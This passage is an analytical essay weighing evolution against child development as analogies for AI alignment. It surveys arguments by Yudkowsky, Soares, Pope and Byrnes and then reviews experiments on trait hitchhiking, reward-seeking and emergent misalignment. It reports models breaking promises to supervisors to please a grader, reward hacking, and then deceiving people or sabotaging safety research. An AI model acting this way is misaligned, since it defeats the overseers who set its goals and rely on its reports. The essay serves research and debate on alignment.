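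Children also do more than absorb what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages without proper grammar end up speaking a full language with its own grammar. Yudkowsky suggests trying to raise a fish as a Mormon to see how much inborn machinery it takes to absorb a culture.

He says people overlook this machinery because it is the same in everyone, while the treatment children receive varies. Twin studies also miss whatever is the same in everyone, which is the best reason not to read their low estimates for the shared environment as a complete account of where values come from.

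The argument is sound against anyone who expects good parenting to work on an arbitrary computer program, but it is weaker against today's language models. Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to write each human-like response into the AI themselves, and he asked whether they would really code an AI that resents its low status and plots a rebellion. Developers of language models haven't had to write in such responses, because the training text is full of resentful servants, sullen teenagers and forgiving friends. A model can't predict that text well without learning how these people respond to kindness and cruelty. When developers then reward considerate answers, they are building on what the model has already learned about people.

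By the same reasoning as this reply, a model that learns forgiveness from human writing can also learn resentment from it, even if no one chose to include it. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, Marks says that AI systems seem to keep leftover drives from their initial training, such as a tendency to produce plausible web text, and that removing the unwanted ones is part of alignment. Predicting what a kind person would say is also different from caring about anyone, just as a novelist can write a convincing saint without being one. The reply therefore shows that AIs can acquire human habits without human drives, but it does not establish which habits will guide a model's decisions once developers start to reward it for results.

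### Evolution's share of the credit

If evolved drives play a large part in how children become decent adults, simple rewards may still produce such adults, but those rewards evolved in a species whose members depended on each other. An optimist about alignment who cites children as evidence is then relying partly on what evolution selected. Training on human text doesn't entirely remove this reliance, because the people who wrote the text had those drives.

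This doesn't by itself make the optimist inconsistent. An optimist can believe both that people's indifference to genetic fitness is weak evidence about AI and that evolution gave people useful social drives. The first belief is about how well a selection process passes on its own standard, and the second is about where those drives came from. But inborn social drives are a plausible cause of children's decency, and AIs don't have them. Under Pope's own rule about causes that AI development lacks, this is another reason to discount childhood as a guide to AI alignment.

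Pope's starting guess, that genes account for half of any human trait, is almost exactly the average heritability that the twin studies reported, so their results don't count against shard theory. Byrnes believes both that genes strongly influence personality and that people learn their goals from reward during their lives, so the genetic evidence doesn't rule out learning from reward. But that evidence does make it harder to believe that almost any reasonable set of rewards would have produced decent people.

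Byrnes wants developers to find out which rewards matter. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he proposes two that might be worth adapting for an AI. "Sympathy Reward" makes it rewarding for a person to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about that person, and Byrnes thinks it leads to pride, honesty and respect for social norms. He would leave out the corresponding drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights.

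He doesn't expect the same drives to produce the same behaviour in a machine, because in people they have always come with a human body, culture and pace of life. An AI whose only drive was sympathy might decide to put everyone on a heroin drip. It might also see people as undeserving of sympathy, much as most of us feel none for bacteria, or waste its sympathy on teddy bears.

The desire for approval may also fail to keep an AI honest. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feels ashamed. An AI far more capable than the people around it might know that they would never catch it. But people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom will expose them, so pride may not depend on the risk of discovery. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time, and his difficulties show that much work remains for anyone who wants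 to repeat the human success by copying its causes.

### Do better tools still help?

Pope and Belrose's contrast between parents' crude tools and developers' finer ones is reassuring only if the parents' tools produced the results. A gardener can grow an oak with a simple trowel because the acorn already has most of what the tree needs, and better tools wouldn't grow one from a pebble. A language model full of human concepts is a much more promising start than a pebble, but that is because of the text it was trained on, not because of parents' record with children.

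The comparison between the tools holds up well, and Byrnes supplies some of the best evidence for it. He contrasts a child's enjoyment of defiant thoughts with the praise parents use to discourage them. The enjoyment immediately follows the thought it rewards and might come 3,000 times a day. The praise comes perhaps a few times a day, sometimes after misbehaviour the parents failed to notice, and the child may not even like it. On this account, parents have little lasting influence because the child's internal rewards have a much stronger effect than their praise.

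Developers have no such competitor when they train a model, since they supply the reward themselves. No twin or adoption study has tested anything like this. As Byrnes points out, such studies cover only what parents commonly do. We therefore can't infer from parents' weak influence that developers' influence is weak too.

The optimists lose their evidence about how much control is enough. If crude parenting were the main cause of decency, a little control would be enough, and developers would already have far more than that. If parents mostly bring out drives that children already have, nobody knows how much control it takes to instil decent values in a learner without those drives. The closest human cases are Herd's sociopaths from normal homes, and parents' crude tools didn't work on them. Finer tools might have worked, but only if the person using them knew what to reward.

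## Whether pessimists make the opposite selection

Pessimists point out, as a warning about AI, that people don't try to leave as many descendants as possible. But they set aside the fact that most people are fairly kind, which they consider an accident of human history. Both facts come from the same evolutionary past, so pessimists need a reason for treating them differently.

### Where the argument depends on evolution

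Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website in 2022, is a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. Some of its points use human evolution as evidence, and others use it to illustrate an argument that could be made without it.

In one point, Yudkowsky predicts that an AI's abilities will jump and that many of the conditions keeping it aligned will fail at about the same time. He bases this on human history, describing a takeoff of about 50,000 years, with farming arriving some 40,000 years in. In his account, farming didn't immediately break the link between what people did and what selection favoured, but contraception and other advanced technology came in a burst near the end, and many of the old assumptions failed together. In another point, he says that training on an exact objective doesn't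 put that objective inside the AI. He cites what happened in "the only case we know about" and adds that he also sees deep theoretical reasons for it.

He gives one of those reasons elsewhere in the list. Training corrects mistaken beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that scores well in training, even if that goal would lead to disaster in other situations. Humans illustrate this, since they became capable enough to reach the Moon while their desires diverged from reproduction. The argument doesn't depend on natural selection, because it is about what training can correct, and the CoinRun agent illustrates it just as well. The prediction about timing does depend on natural selection, since it relies on that single history.

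Yudkowsky expected readers to object that gradient descent differs from evolution, for example because the genome can carry so little information into a mind. He replied that such readers give weight to other examples and neglect the only one in which an outer process produced a general intelligence. Evolution is the only example if the relevant class is "outer processes that produced a general intelligence", but a class of "learning processes that adjusted a network until it was generally intelligent" would include every child's learning and exclude evolution. AI training could fit both descriptions, and choosing the first excludes childhood learning before anyone has compared the causes involved.

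He also advised being especially sceptical of objectors who don't name "equally lethal" dangers of their own. This may guard against wishful thinking, but it means judging an objection by how pessimistic its author is.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to evolution in their 2025 book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". In a review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson summarized the book's case as being that knowing how selection or training produced a mind is little help in predicting what it will want elsewhere. For example, hardly anyone could have foreseen our taste for ice cream and sucralose (a sweetener), our use of contraception, or the peacock's enormous tail. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots shouldn't give us hope,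 he began his answer with the book's analogy to human evolution.

Readers disagree about how much the analogy is meant to show. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* calls it the book's primary argument that alignment by gradient descent will fail. One defender says the analogy was originally meant only to show that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce a creature that wants it. The philosopher Will MacAskill accepts that use but thinks evolution is a bad guide to how hard alignment is.

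Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that many people do want children in *A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website. Like TekhneMakre, they mention sperm banks, and they add that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. These examples don't show how often other training processes would have the same result.

Soares had separated the two questions himself in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He hoped everyone could agree that people regularly trade fitness off against other things. His more controversial claim was that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. This conditional claim is about how bad a partial success would be, so a pessimist still has to show that AI training will do no better than evolution did.

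Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have debated the related hope that AIs might be at least slightly nice to people, as people are to animals. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* reviews their exchange and concludes that the question is unresolved. Christiano treats human kindness as part of the evidence, while Soares argues in detail for leaving it out.

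### Soares on human kindness

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares answered people, shard theorists among them, who hope that an AI rewarded for treating others well will come to care about them. He gave four reasons for doubt:

1. Kindness helped our ancestors to have more children, presumably by making alliances easier. Other traits could have done the same work, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that allies could easily read.
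2. Human kindness has many details that could have been different, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating provoke anger. An AI that filled in those details differently might have something that we wouldn't recognize as kindness.
3. Empathy may depend on a quirk of the brain. If people understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, imagining someone else's pain can easily hurt. An AI might understand people in a completely different way.
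4. An AI that reflects on its own aims might find conflicts among them and resolve these by discarding its kindness.

The third reason develops the point of Yudkowsky's detached lever, that kind treatment works only on a mind equipped to respond to it.

Soares's reasoning has the same form as Pope's. Pope says that people ignore genetic fitness because of features of evolution that AI training lacks. Soares says that people are kind because of features of human history and human brains that AIs will lack. Anyone who discounts kindness on these grounds needs a reason not to discount the human failure to pursue fitness as well.

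Soares can point to a relevant difference, which is that kindness is one particular outcome, while "something other than the intended goal" covers nearly all of them. Because combination locks vary, the fact that one opens at 4719 is no reason to expect the next to open at 4719. For the same reason, if a random guess fails on the first lock, a random guess will probably fail on the next one too. Similarly, if minds can turn out in countless ways, an AI is unlikely to turn out the way we did, and it is likely to miss any narrow target that nobody can aim at.

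The defence works only to the extent that developers are guessing. They choose data and rewards for a purpose, and the dispute is largely about how well those choices achieve it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, discussed the book in a December 2025 talk in which he spoke for himself. Like Pope, he thinks AIs have an advantage over early humans here, because human writing plausibly gives them concepts such as goodness to aim at.

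Pessimists who discount human kindness as an accident of history should also discount how far humans have departed from fitness, and how late and suddenly it happened. It was also an accident that our ancestors lacked the concept of fitness and that contraception arrived when it did. Human evolution would still be evidence that a selected creature can want something other than fitness, but it would no longer support the prediction in *AGI Ruin* about timing.

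A comment under *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* gives a better reason for discounting human kindness, because it identifies a cause of that kindness. Drawing on the philosopher Brian Skyrms, the commenter explains that genes spread locally, so neighbours tend to share strategies and a cooperative individual often meets other cooperators. Our ancestors also dealt with the same individuals repeatedly. A powerful AI will have no such past with us, and little reason to expect its choices to match ours. This difference is relevant, but it concerns only one route to kindness, and a language model might acquire kind habits from text.

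Soares doubts that learning from people would be enough to align an AI. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, he imagines training an AI on a vast record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts. The AI might learn to think exactly as von Neumann did, then use that thinking to notice that it isn't human and ask what it really wants. The same patterns of thought would lead to different results in a mind with different motives. But this assumes that the AI has other motives underneath the patterns it has learned. If training on human thought also shapes its motives, the example doesn't show that those motives will be alien.

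### One failure and one success

The pessimists' selection also has a simpler defence. One collapsed bridge shows engineers that a new design can fail, but they need more than one standing bridge to know that it is safe. In the same way, a pessimist may take the human departure from pursuing genetic fitness seriously and still find little reassurance in human kindness.

The defence is sound, but it owes more to the stakes than to the evidence. Suppose that someone knows nothing about how often a process fails, and considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After $n$ trials with $f$ failures, the probability that the next trial fails is

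$$\frac{f+1}{n+2}$$

One failed trial raises the estimated chance of failure from 1/2 to 2/3, and one successful trial lowers it by the same amount, to 1/3. But one success doesn't justify opening a bridge, because a one-in-three chance of collapse is still much too high.

That is enough for a pessimist who wants developers to stop until they can rule out disaster. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a stronger claim, about what will happen and not just what might. *AGI Ruin* likewise states as a general rule that abilities carry over to new situations better than alignment does. One human case can't establish such a rule, just as the existence of kind adults can't establish that AIs will be kind.

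Carlsmith sees the same lopsidedness in how some people respond to AI itself. Many were alarmed by Sydney, the early Bing chatbot whose behaviour struck them as alien, but were not reassured by the better-behaved assistants that followed. This is inconsistent with the rules of probability, because if seeing strange behaviour would raise your estimate of the danger, not seeing it must lower that estimate at least a little.

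Good behaviour need not lower a pessimist's estimate of the danger by much. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a training method is dangerous and a 10% chance that the next model it produces will behave alarmingly. If alarming behaviour would raise your estimate of the danger to 90%, good behaviour should lower it only to about 46%. Soares's squirrels are a similar case, because he expects them to behave well whether or not they would later invent birth control. He can reasonably treat their good behaviour as weak evidence, but he can't treat it as no evidence unless bad behaviour would also have left his estimate unchanged.

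### What went wrong with ice cream?

Soares expects AIs to care about strange correlates of whatever earned them reward, and he uses food as an analogy. Selection for fitness gave people complicated tastes, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted, rather than a preference for whatever food they think will help them leave descendants.

A critic in the same online discussion objected, like Pope, that people learn to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. A love of ice cream is a failure by the standard of genetic fitness, but it is a success by the standard of the brain's reward circuitry, because the learner came to want what produced the reward. So the pessimists' best-known example of evolution's failure depends on human learning having worked as the optimists describe. A pessimist who uses it can't also dismiss a person's learning as irrelevant to AI.

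Pope accepts that the example is still a reason for developers to choose rewards carefully. Vaniver expects them to reward the wrong things anyway, because they will prefer a simple measure to a correct one. Sucralose illustrates this better than ice cream does, because it triggers the tongue's sugar detector without supplying the energy that made sugar worth detecting.

In his reply to Pope and Belrose, Soares says that the link between what motivates people and what selection favoured failed to carry over to the modern world. People were never trying to work out the facts about fitness and act on them, so he says a mistake about those facts doesn't explain why they invented birth control and ice cream. He expects an AI to predict easily what people want but to care about other things, which match what people want only in training and only while the AI's abilities are limited. He accuses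 Pope and Belrose of confusing an AI's understanding of human values with its caring about them.

Pope answered that Soares, who admitted to only skimming the essay, had misread its argument, which was about the order in which an AI learns things. Pope argued that human values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions, so an AI should adopt them long before it can destroy civilization. He also said that inferring facts about machine learning from evolution was only slightly less absurd than inferring facts about cheesy humour from dairy products.

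The ice cream example gives some support to Pope's point about order, since babies can taste sweetness long before they can think about genetic fitness. But when reward training begins, a language model may already know both what is good for a user and what the user will rate highly. The history of human diets can't show which of the two the training would strengthen.

The critic also asked whether evolution had ever helped anyone predict anything about AI except doom. Brain research has inspired working designs, including networks for recognizing images and methods that let an AI relearn from stored experience, and the critic knew of no equivalent from evolution. A defender of the analogy offered several parallels. Species that adapt closely to one niche do badly outside it, much as a model can fit its training data too closely and fail on anything new. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose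 out to ordinary ones when there are no antibiotics, and models hardened against attack tend to perform worse overall. The critic replied that such parallels are easy to find once the results are known. I think they show that evolution is a reasonable source of broad expectations about selection, which is all the modest version of the analogy requires. But they don't make it a better guide than the brain to how a particular learner forms its goals.

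### Doomimir and Simplicia

Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* is between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir promises empirical evidence for his views but cites human evolution again. This dismays Simplicia, who had hoped for evidence from this century about artificial minds.

Simplicia prefers to compare training with breeding. People have bred loyal dogs, and she expects that if they also bred dogs for intelligence, the dogs would stay roughly loyal even as they became smarter than us. Doomimir answers with examples of breeding that went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate each other's larvae instead of restraining their breeding. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got bullies that made their neighbours lay less.

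Those cases help the pessimist more than natural selection does, because a breeder chose the standard and could watch the animals. Simplicia replies that the results would surprise only a breeder who hadn't thought about what the selection really favoured. She also thinks developers can be much more exact. Natural selection depended only on which genes spread, whereas a language model learns from billions of examples of the output its developers want.

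Doomimir objects that such a model is bound to look good because its developers trained it to seem good to them, and that early humans would also have looked as though they were pursuing fitness. Simplicia doubts this, because she thinks aliens watching early humans could have predicted that the humans' civilized descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about gene counts. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have predicted this. He adds that they could also predict what today's language models will end up caring about, but the three things he names are untranslatable.

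It is a good joke, but if a careful observer could have predicted human desires, the human case doesn't show that a trained mind's goals are unpredictable. It shows that the observer should study what the learner finds rewarding. I doubt the aliens could have predicted that people would prefer their ice cream frozen, but they could have predicted a sweet tooth. Whether such a forecast is good enough depends on how closely an AI's goals have to match ours.

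The two characters also disagree about this. Doomimir supposes that our survival might require 100 bits of information about the AI's goals, which would make the chance of getting suitable goals at random about 1 in $10^{30}$. He thinks current methods might supply a few of those bits. Simplicia suspects that a wider range of goals would let us survive.

The number is less frightening than it looks. If a model chooses among 50,000 tokens, picking out one particular seven-token sentence takes

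$$7 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 109 \text{ bits}$$

and language models complete familiar sentences all the time. Training can hit very narrow targets when the data show where they are. Doomimir's real worry is about situations that the data don't cover, in which several goals would have produced the same answers during training. Evolution gives an example of that problem without showing how common it is in networks trained on text.

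Davis wrote both sides of the dialogue, so Yudkowsky and Soares aren't committed to Doomimir's concessions. But Doomimir's claim that evolution is the only example of its kind closely follows *AGI Ruin*.

### Ev, who designed humans

Byrnes expects advanced AI to be ruthless by default, but he agrees with Pope that natural selection differs too much from probable AI training to offer detailed lessons. He compares training with what a person learns in a lifetime instead. To show that this comparison is worrying too, he replaces evolution with an imaginary demigod called Ev:

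1. About 100,000 years ago, Ev sets out to design human beings who will be good at spreading their genes.
2. She gives them brains that can learn about the world, but she can't make them want genetic fitness directly. She has to steer their learning with innate drives.
3. She chooses the drives sensibly. Injuries hurt, sugar is rewarding when a person is hungry, and new places are interesting.
4. She tests her humans in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she intended, and leaves them alone for 100,000 years.
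5. When she comes back, people are following fashions and horoscopes. They take drugs to change the appetite and attention she gave them, and they satisfy her drive to explore by playing video games indoors.

In this story, Ev stands for AI programmers, the drives for the rewards they write, and a human lifetime for a training run. Pope had objected that programmers choose their methods for very different reasons than evolution "chose" its own. That objection doesn't apply to Ev, who plans ahead and tests her work. Her humans still surprise her, because they keep inventing things that weren't in her tests. Her wasps and trees sometimes surprise her too, but usually because something else has changed their surroundings, whereas humans change their own.

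Byrnes claims only that modern humans would surprise Ev, that AIs might surprise their programmers in the same way, and that the surprise could be unpleasant. He doesn't claim that Ev should be disappointed. If people replaced their DNA with some other molecule, she might be delighted or appalled, depending on which goal one invents for her. He agrees with Sotala that the old drives are still at work, but thinks a designer who saw only ancient Africa would hardly have expected modern life.

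The weakest part of the story is Ev's long absence. Byrnes accepts that developers can supervise their AIs and that this "really changes the mental image". Ev could also express her wishes only through crude drives, and one reader pointed out that developers give a language model far more detailed guidance. Another argued that inborn rewards have to respond to simple sensations because the genome can't hold much information. Educated adults frame their goals in concepts, which apply more reliably in new situations, so developers might do better to give an AI its goals in that form.

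Byrnes takes this option seriously but doubts that it settles the matter. He is thinking of AIs that come up with ideas, judge them and build on the good ones for years without human help. Such an AI would keep changing its own circumstances and its understanding of them, and a goal that was clear at the start might not stay clear. He may be wrong, but he reaches this conclusion using the analogy the optimists recommend rather than the gloomier one.

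### Why aren't people ruthless?

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes admits that pessimists like him need to explain why most people aren't ruthless in pursuing their goals, if intelligent agents naturally are. He finds the usual answers unsatisfying, including shard theory and the suggestion that people aren't clever enough.

Byrnes's own answer is Approval Reward, the drive that makes it pleasant to think that someone you admire approves of you. An ordinary AI reward responds to what the AI does. If you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following the rules, Byrnes thinks the robot will learn to want you to notice it following the rules, and will become deceptive. Approval Reward also responds to a person's thoughts, so it can make someone proud of keeping a rule when nobody is watching. Byrnes guesses that it operates thousands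 of times a day.

He uses it to explain behaviour that past reward seems unable to explain. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years has never been a doctor, so no reward for being one can have shaped the choice. Byrnes thinks pride in the plan is rewarding straight away. People who save for a car likewise enjoy telling their friends about it, or imagining what their friends would think.

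The drive also affects how people feel about their own desires. Most of us want desires that our friends and heroes would admire, so we can welcome a change in our values. An agent without Approval Reward would usually want to keep its goals, because it is less likely to achieve something it no longer wants.

This creates a problem for Soares's fourth reason for discounting kindness, that reflection would destroy it. His examples of reflection come from human life. A person who enjoys sneering at rivals has a slight doubt about it and eventually reforms, while others read some philosophy and become committed nihilists. Byrnes attributes conflicts between our urges and our ideals mainly to Approval Reward. He expects that reflection would leave an AI without it with much the same desires and better plans for satisfying them.

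If Byrnes is right, Soares is generalizing from a quirk of human minds, which Soares's own third reason warns against. He would then be treating human reflection as a warning but not treating human kindness as grounds for hope, although the same drive may lie behind both. I think this is the closest the pessimists come to a double standard of their own. Soares has a partial defence. He grants that his specific examples are implausible and says he means only that small differences in how a mind settles its conflicts can have large effects.

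Whether AIs will have anything like Approval Reward depends, for Byrnes, on how developers build them:

- Language models imitate people, so they already show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or fragile. Asked who is right, Byrnes writes, "Beats me."
- AIs that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning will lack it unless programmers write it into the reward, and nobody yet knows how to do that.
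- Idealized agents that simply maximize some quantity can't have it at all, as far as he can tell.

Byrnes presents the argument as a challenge to both camps. Optimists can't assume that learning from reward normally produces decency, because in people it may depend on a very unusual reward. But most people aren't ruthless, so pessimists can't assume that every capable agent will be, and engineers might be able to copy whatever makes people decent. His own pessimism rests on the second kind of AI, since he doesn't expect language models to develop into AGI. If they do, the key question is whether the considerate habits they copy from people can survive further training, since they may lack the drive behind those habits.

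## What experiments on AI systems say about both analogies

Researchers can test whether the considerate habits that language models copy from people survive further training. Several groups have trained models for one purpose and measured what else changed. Their results also help to judge the two analogies, because a good analogy should have helped people predict them.

### What each analogy predicts

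| Question | Evolution analogy | Human-learning analogy |
|---|---|---|
| What will an AI come to pursue? | Things that merely went along with the training objective, as sugar and sex went along with fitness | Mostly the things that earned it reward, and sometimes reward itself, as in addiction |
| What will it do once it knows what its training rewards? | Carry on as before, as people did when they learned about fitness | Usually carry on as before, though some people chase the reward |
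| How far will a lesson learned in one setting spread? | No clear prediction | Not very far, if values depend on context as shard theory holds |

These predictions are loose enough to fit many results in hindsight. The CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was always on the right during training. A pessimist can say that it pursued something that merely accompanied reward, as people pursue sugar, while an optimist can say that it came to value whatever it was doing when rewarded, as a child comes to like juice. The experiment showed that goal misgeneralization happens in trained networks, but it isn't evidence for one analogy over the other.

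A prediction deserves more credit if someone made it before seeing the result, which few people in this debate did. Marks did in 2023, when he worried that an AI might come to value its raters' thumbs-up button. Shard theory is also based on human learning, but it implies that an AI should take little interest in the reward itself.

### Traits that come along with reward

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can change language models in a similar way. If the answers that earn reward tend to share some other property, training makes that property more common, even though nobody rewards it.

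They describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $s$ measures how much of the trait an answer has, $T$ is the average of $s$ over all the model's answers, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of an answer. The second term is needed only when the same answer can get a different trait score after the step, which can't happen if researchers score the trait from the text alone.

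Suppose a model agrees with the user's guess in 50 of every 100 answers, and that 40 of those 50 are correct, compared with 10 of the other 50. A training step then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. Agreement rises to 40 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 56 in every 100, although only correctness was rewarded. The increase of 0.06 equals the covariance between agreement and the multiplier.

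Soubki and colleagues tried this on a small language model with half a billion weights. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints, such as a remark that another person had suggested D, and rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90%, and did three training runs at each level. They then gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong hints, switched each hint to a different wrong answer, and checked whether the models' answers changed too.

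When models had been trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, switching the hint made almost no difference. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. But when the hints had been right half the time, one of the three models followed almost every wrong hint. Two did so at 75%, and two at 90%.

A model that always follows a hint that is right half the time gets only half the possible reward. A model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. Following the hint therefore wasn't the best way to satisfy the training objective, but it was presumably easier to learn than arithmetic.

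Using an equation from evolutionary biology doesn't by itself support the evolution analogy, because the equation follows from the definitions of an average and a probability. It holds for any process that makes some things more common and others rarer, and scholars have also applied it to human culture and learning algorithms. It would also hold for a pupil who earns praise for right answers and mostly gets them by agreeing with a clever friend. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes that have already happened, which can't by itself forecast a training run.

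The experiment provides a rate, which neither analogy can. The model ended up following the hint in five of the nine runs where the hint was better than a guess. The rate could be very different for a larger model or another task, but researchers can measure it there too. The runs also show that the training objective doesn't determine the outcome, since models with the same reward and equally reliable hints turned out differently.

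### Siding with the grader

A hint is separate from the reward, but it is harder to tell whether a model's goal is to do what its developers intend or just to get a high score. Both goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the scoring rewards what the developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run for capabilities that included no safety training.

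They made two versions of each copy by training it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One version's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave each version coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

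| Copy of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap matters more than the individual rates. The documents mention honesty so often that they made the early copy keep more promises in both versions. This may be why its 40% is so far below the late copy's 87%.

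The researchers also tested trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership or a fictional European law as training continued. Its choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties. So training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to instructions in general.

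An earlier version of the method had failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it only that European law favoured a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. The improved method removed this ambiguity by setting two parties against each other. When the researchers tried it on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership, it correctly identified whom each was trying to please.

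The evolution analogy only partly fits this result. The late copy knew what its developers were said to prefer and often did something else, as pessimists would expect. But the model pursued what it believed its training rewarded, whereas people who learn what natural selection favours rarely start to pursue it. Natural selection also has no counterpart to OpenAI's leadership, whose wishes can differ from the score.

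Human learning is the closer comparison, because a child can also face this kind of conflict between what its parents want and what it finds rewarding. But the comparison doesn't favour the optimists here, because the result was closer to Marks's worry about the thumbs-up button than to what shard theory would predict. A likely reason is that a language model, unlike a baby, has read about how it will be rewarded before the rewards begin.

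The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Shard theory would lead one to expect this result. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, where they expected the effect to be strongest. They also found that the effect depends on what developers reward. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, but a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

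*Physics of RL*, a post online by March 2026, had already proposed why some training runs would produce reward-seeking and others wouldn't. It uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. For example, suppose a model earns 1,000 rewards spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can contribute to at most 100 of those rewards, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can contribute to all 1,000. With a hundred kinds, the narrow habit can contribute to at most 10. In the post's model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

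*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test arguments they have so far made mostly in words.

If varied training does favour reward-seeking, developers have a problem, because they usually correct a proxy by making the training more varied. Scattering the coins in CoinRun would stop an agent from earning reward just by running right. But a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward earns full reward in every variation, so Højmark and colleagues doubt that variety would remove reward-seeking. By the same reasoning, varied training favours any habit that earns reward in every variation, which would include honesty if graders could reliably detect it.

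### Bad habits and good habits both spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found that it can also arise from reward hacking, where a model learns to earn reward through a loophole without doing the task properly. In this research, models that learned one kind of misbehaviour went on to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research.

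Neither analogy predicted this result well. Shard theory implies that a habit the model acquired while coding should mostly affect coding. The evolution analogy implies that an AI will pursue whatever went along with reward in training, but coding exercises don't involve giving users harmful advice. Belyaev's foxes are a better match, since selecting for one trait also changed apparently unrelated ones, but they show only that side effects happen, not which ones to expect.

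The usual explanation is that a language model has learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of people. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in other people's code probably lies and does harm in other ways, so training on such code makes the model more likely to act like that sort of person in general. Neither a newborn nor a species starts with many characters to imitate, so neither analogy gave reason to expect this.

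Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, fits the explanation. Developers tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed, which makes cheating less of a sign of bad character. Højmark and colleagues say this narrows the gap between what developers intend and what they reward, but warn that unwanted behaviour can still spread.

If bad behaviour can spread like this, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. A language model wrote difficult conversations that called for these traits in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a good answer had to correct an unsupported medical claim. The researchers then trained two models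 with the same amount of computing power, one on ordinary data and the other on the same data with 5% replaced by the new conversations.

The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not built for this purpose, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The tests covered deception, cheating, safety and health advice. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

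In a stricter experiment, the special 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, and the researchers tested the model on other subjects. It beat the ordinary model on 17 of 19 tests. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That is still a poor score, but the special training clearly improved the model's behavior in subjects far from health.

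This is more encouraging than the evidence about human upbringing, in which ordinary differences between homes seem to have little effect on adult personality. It supports the optimists' claim that developers have better tools than parents, but not the idea that AIs will become decent in the way children do. Byrnes suspects that parents' influence fades because people never stop learning. The OpenAI team looked for a similar fading by giving both models further training on unsafe medical answers. The model with the special training lost less of its good behaviour, though the researchers don't yet know why.

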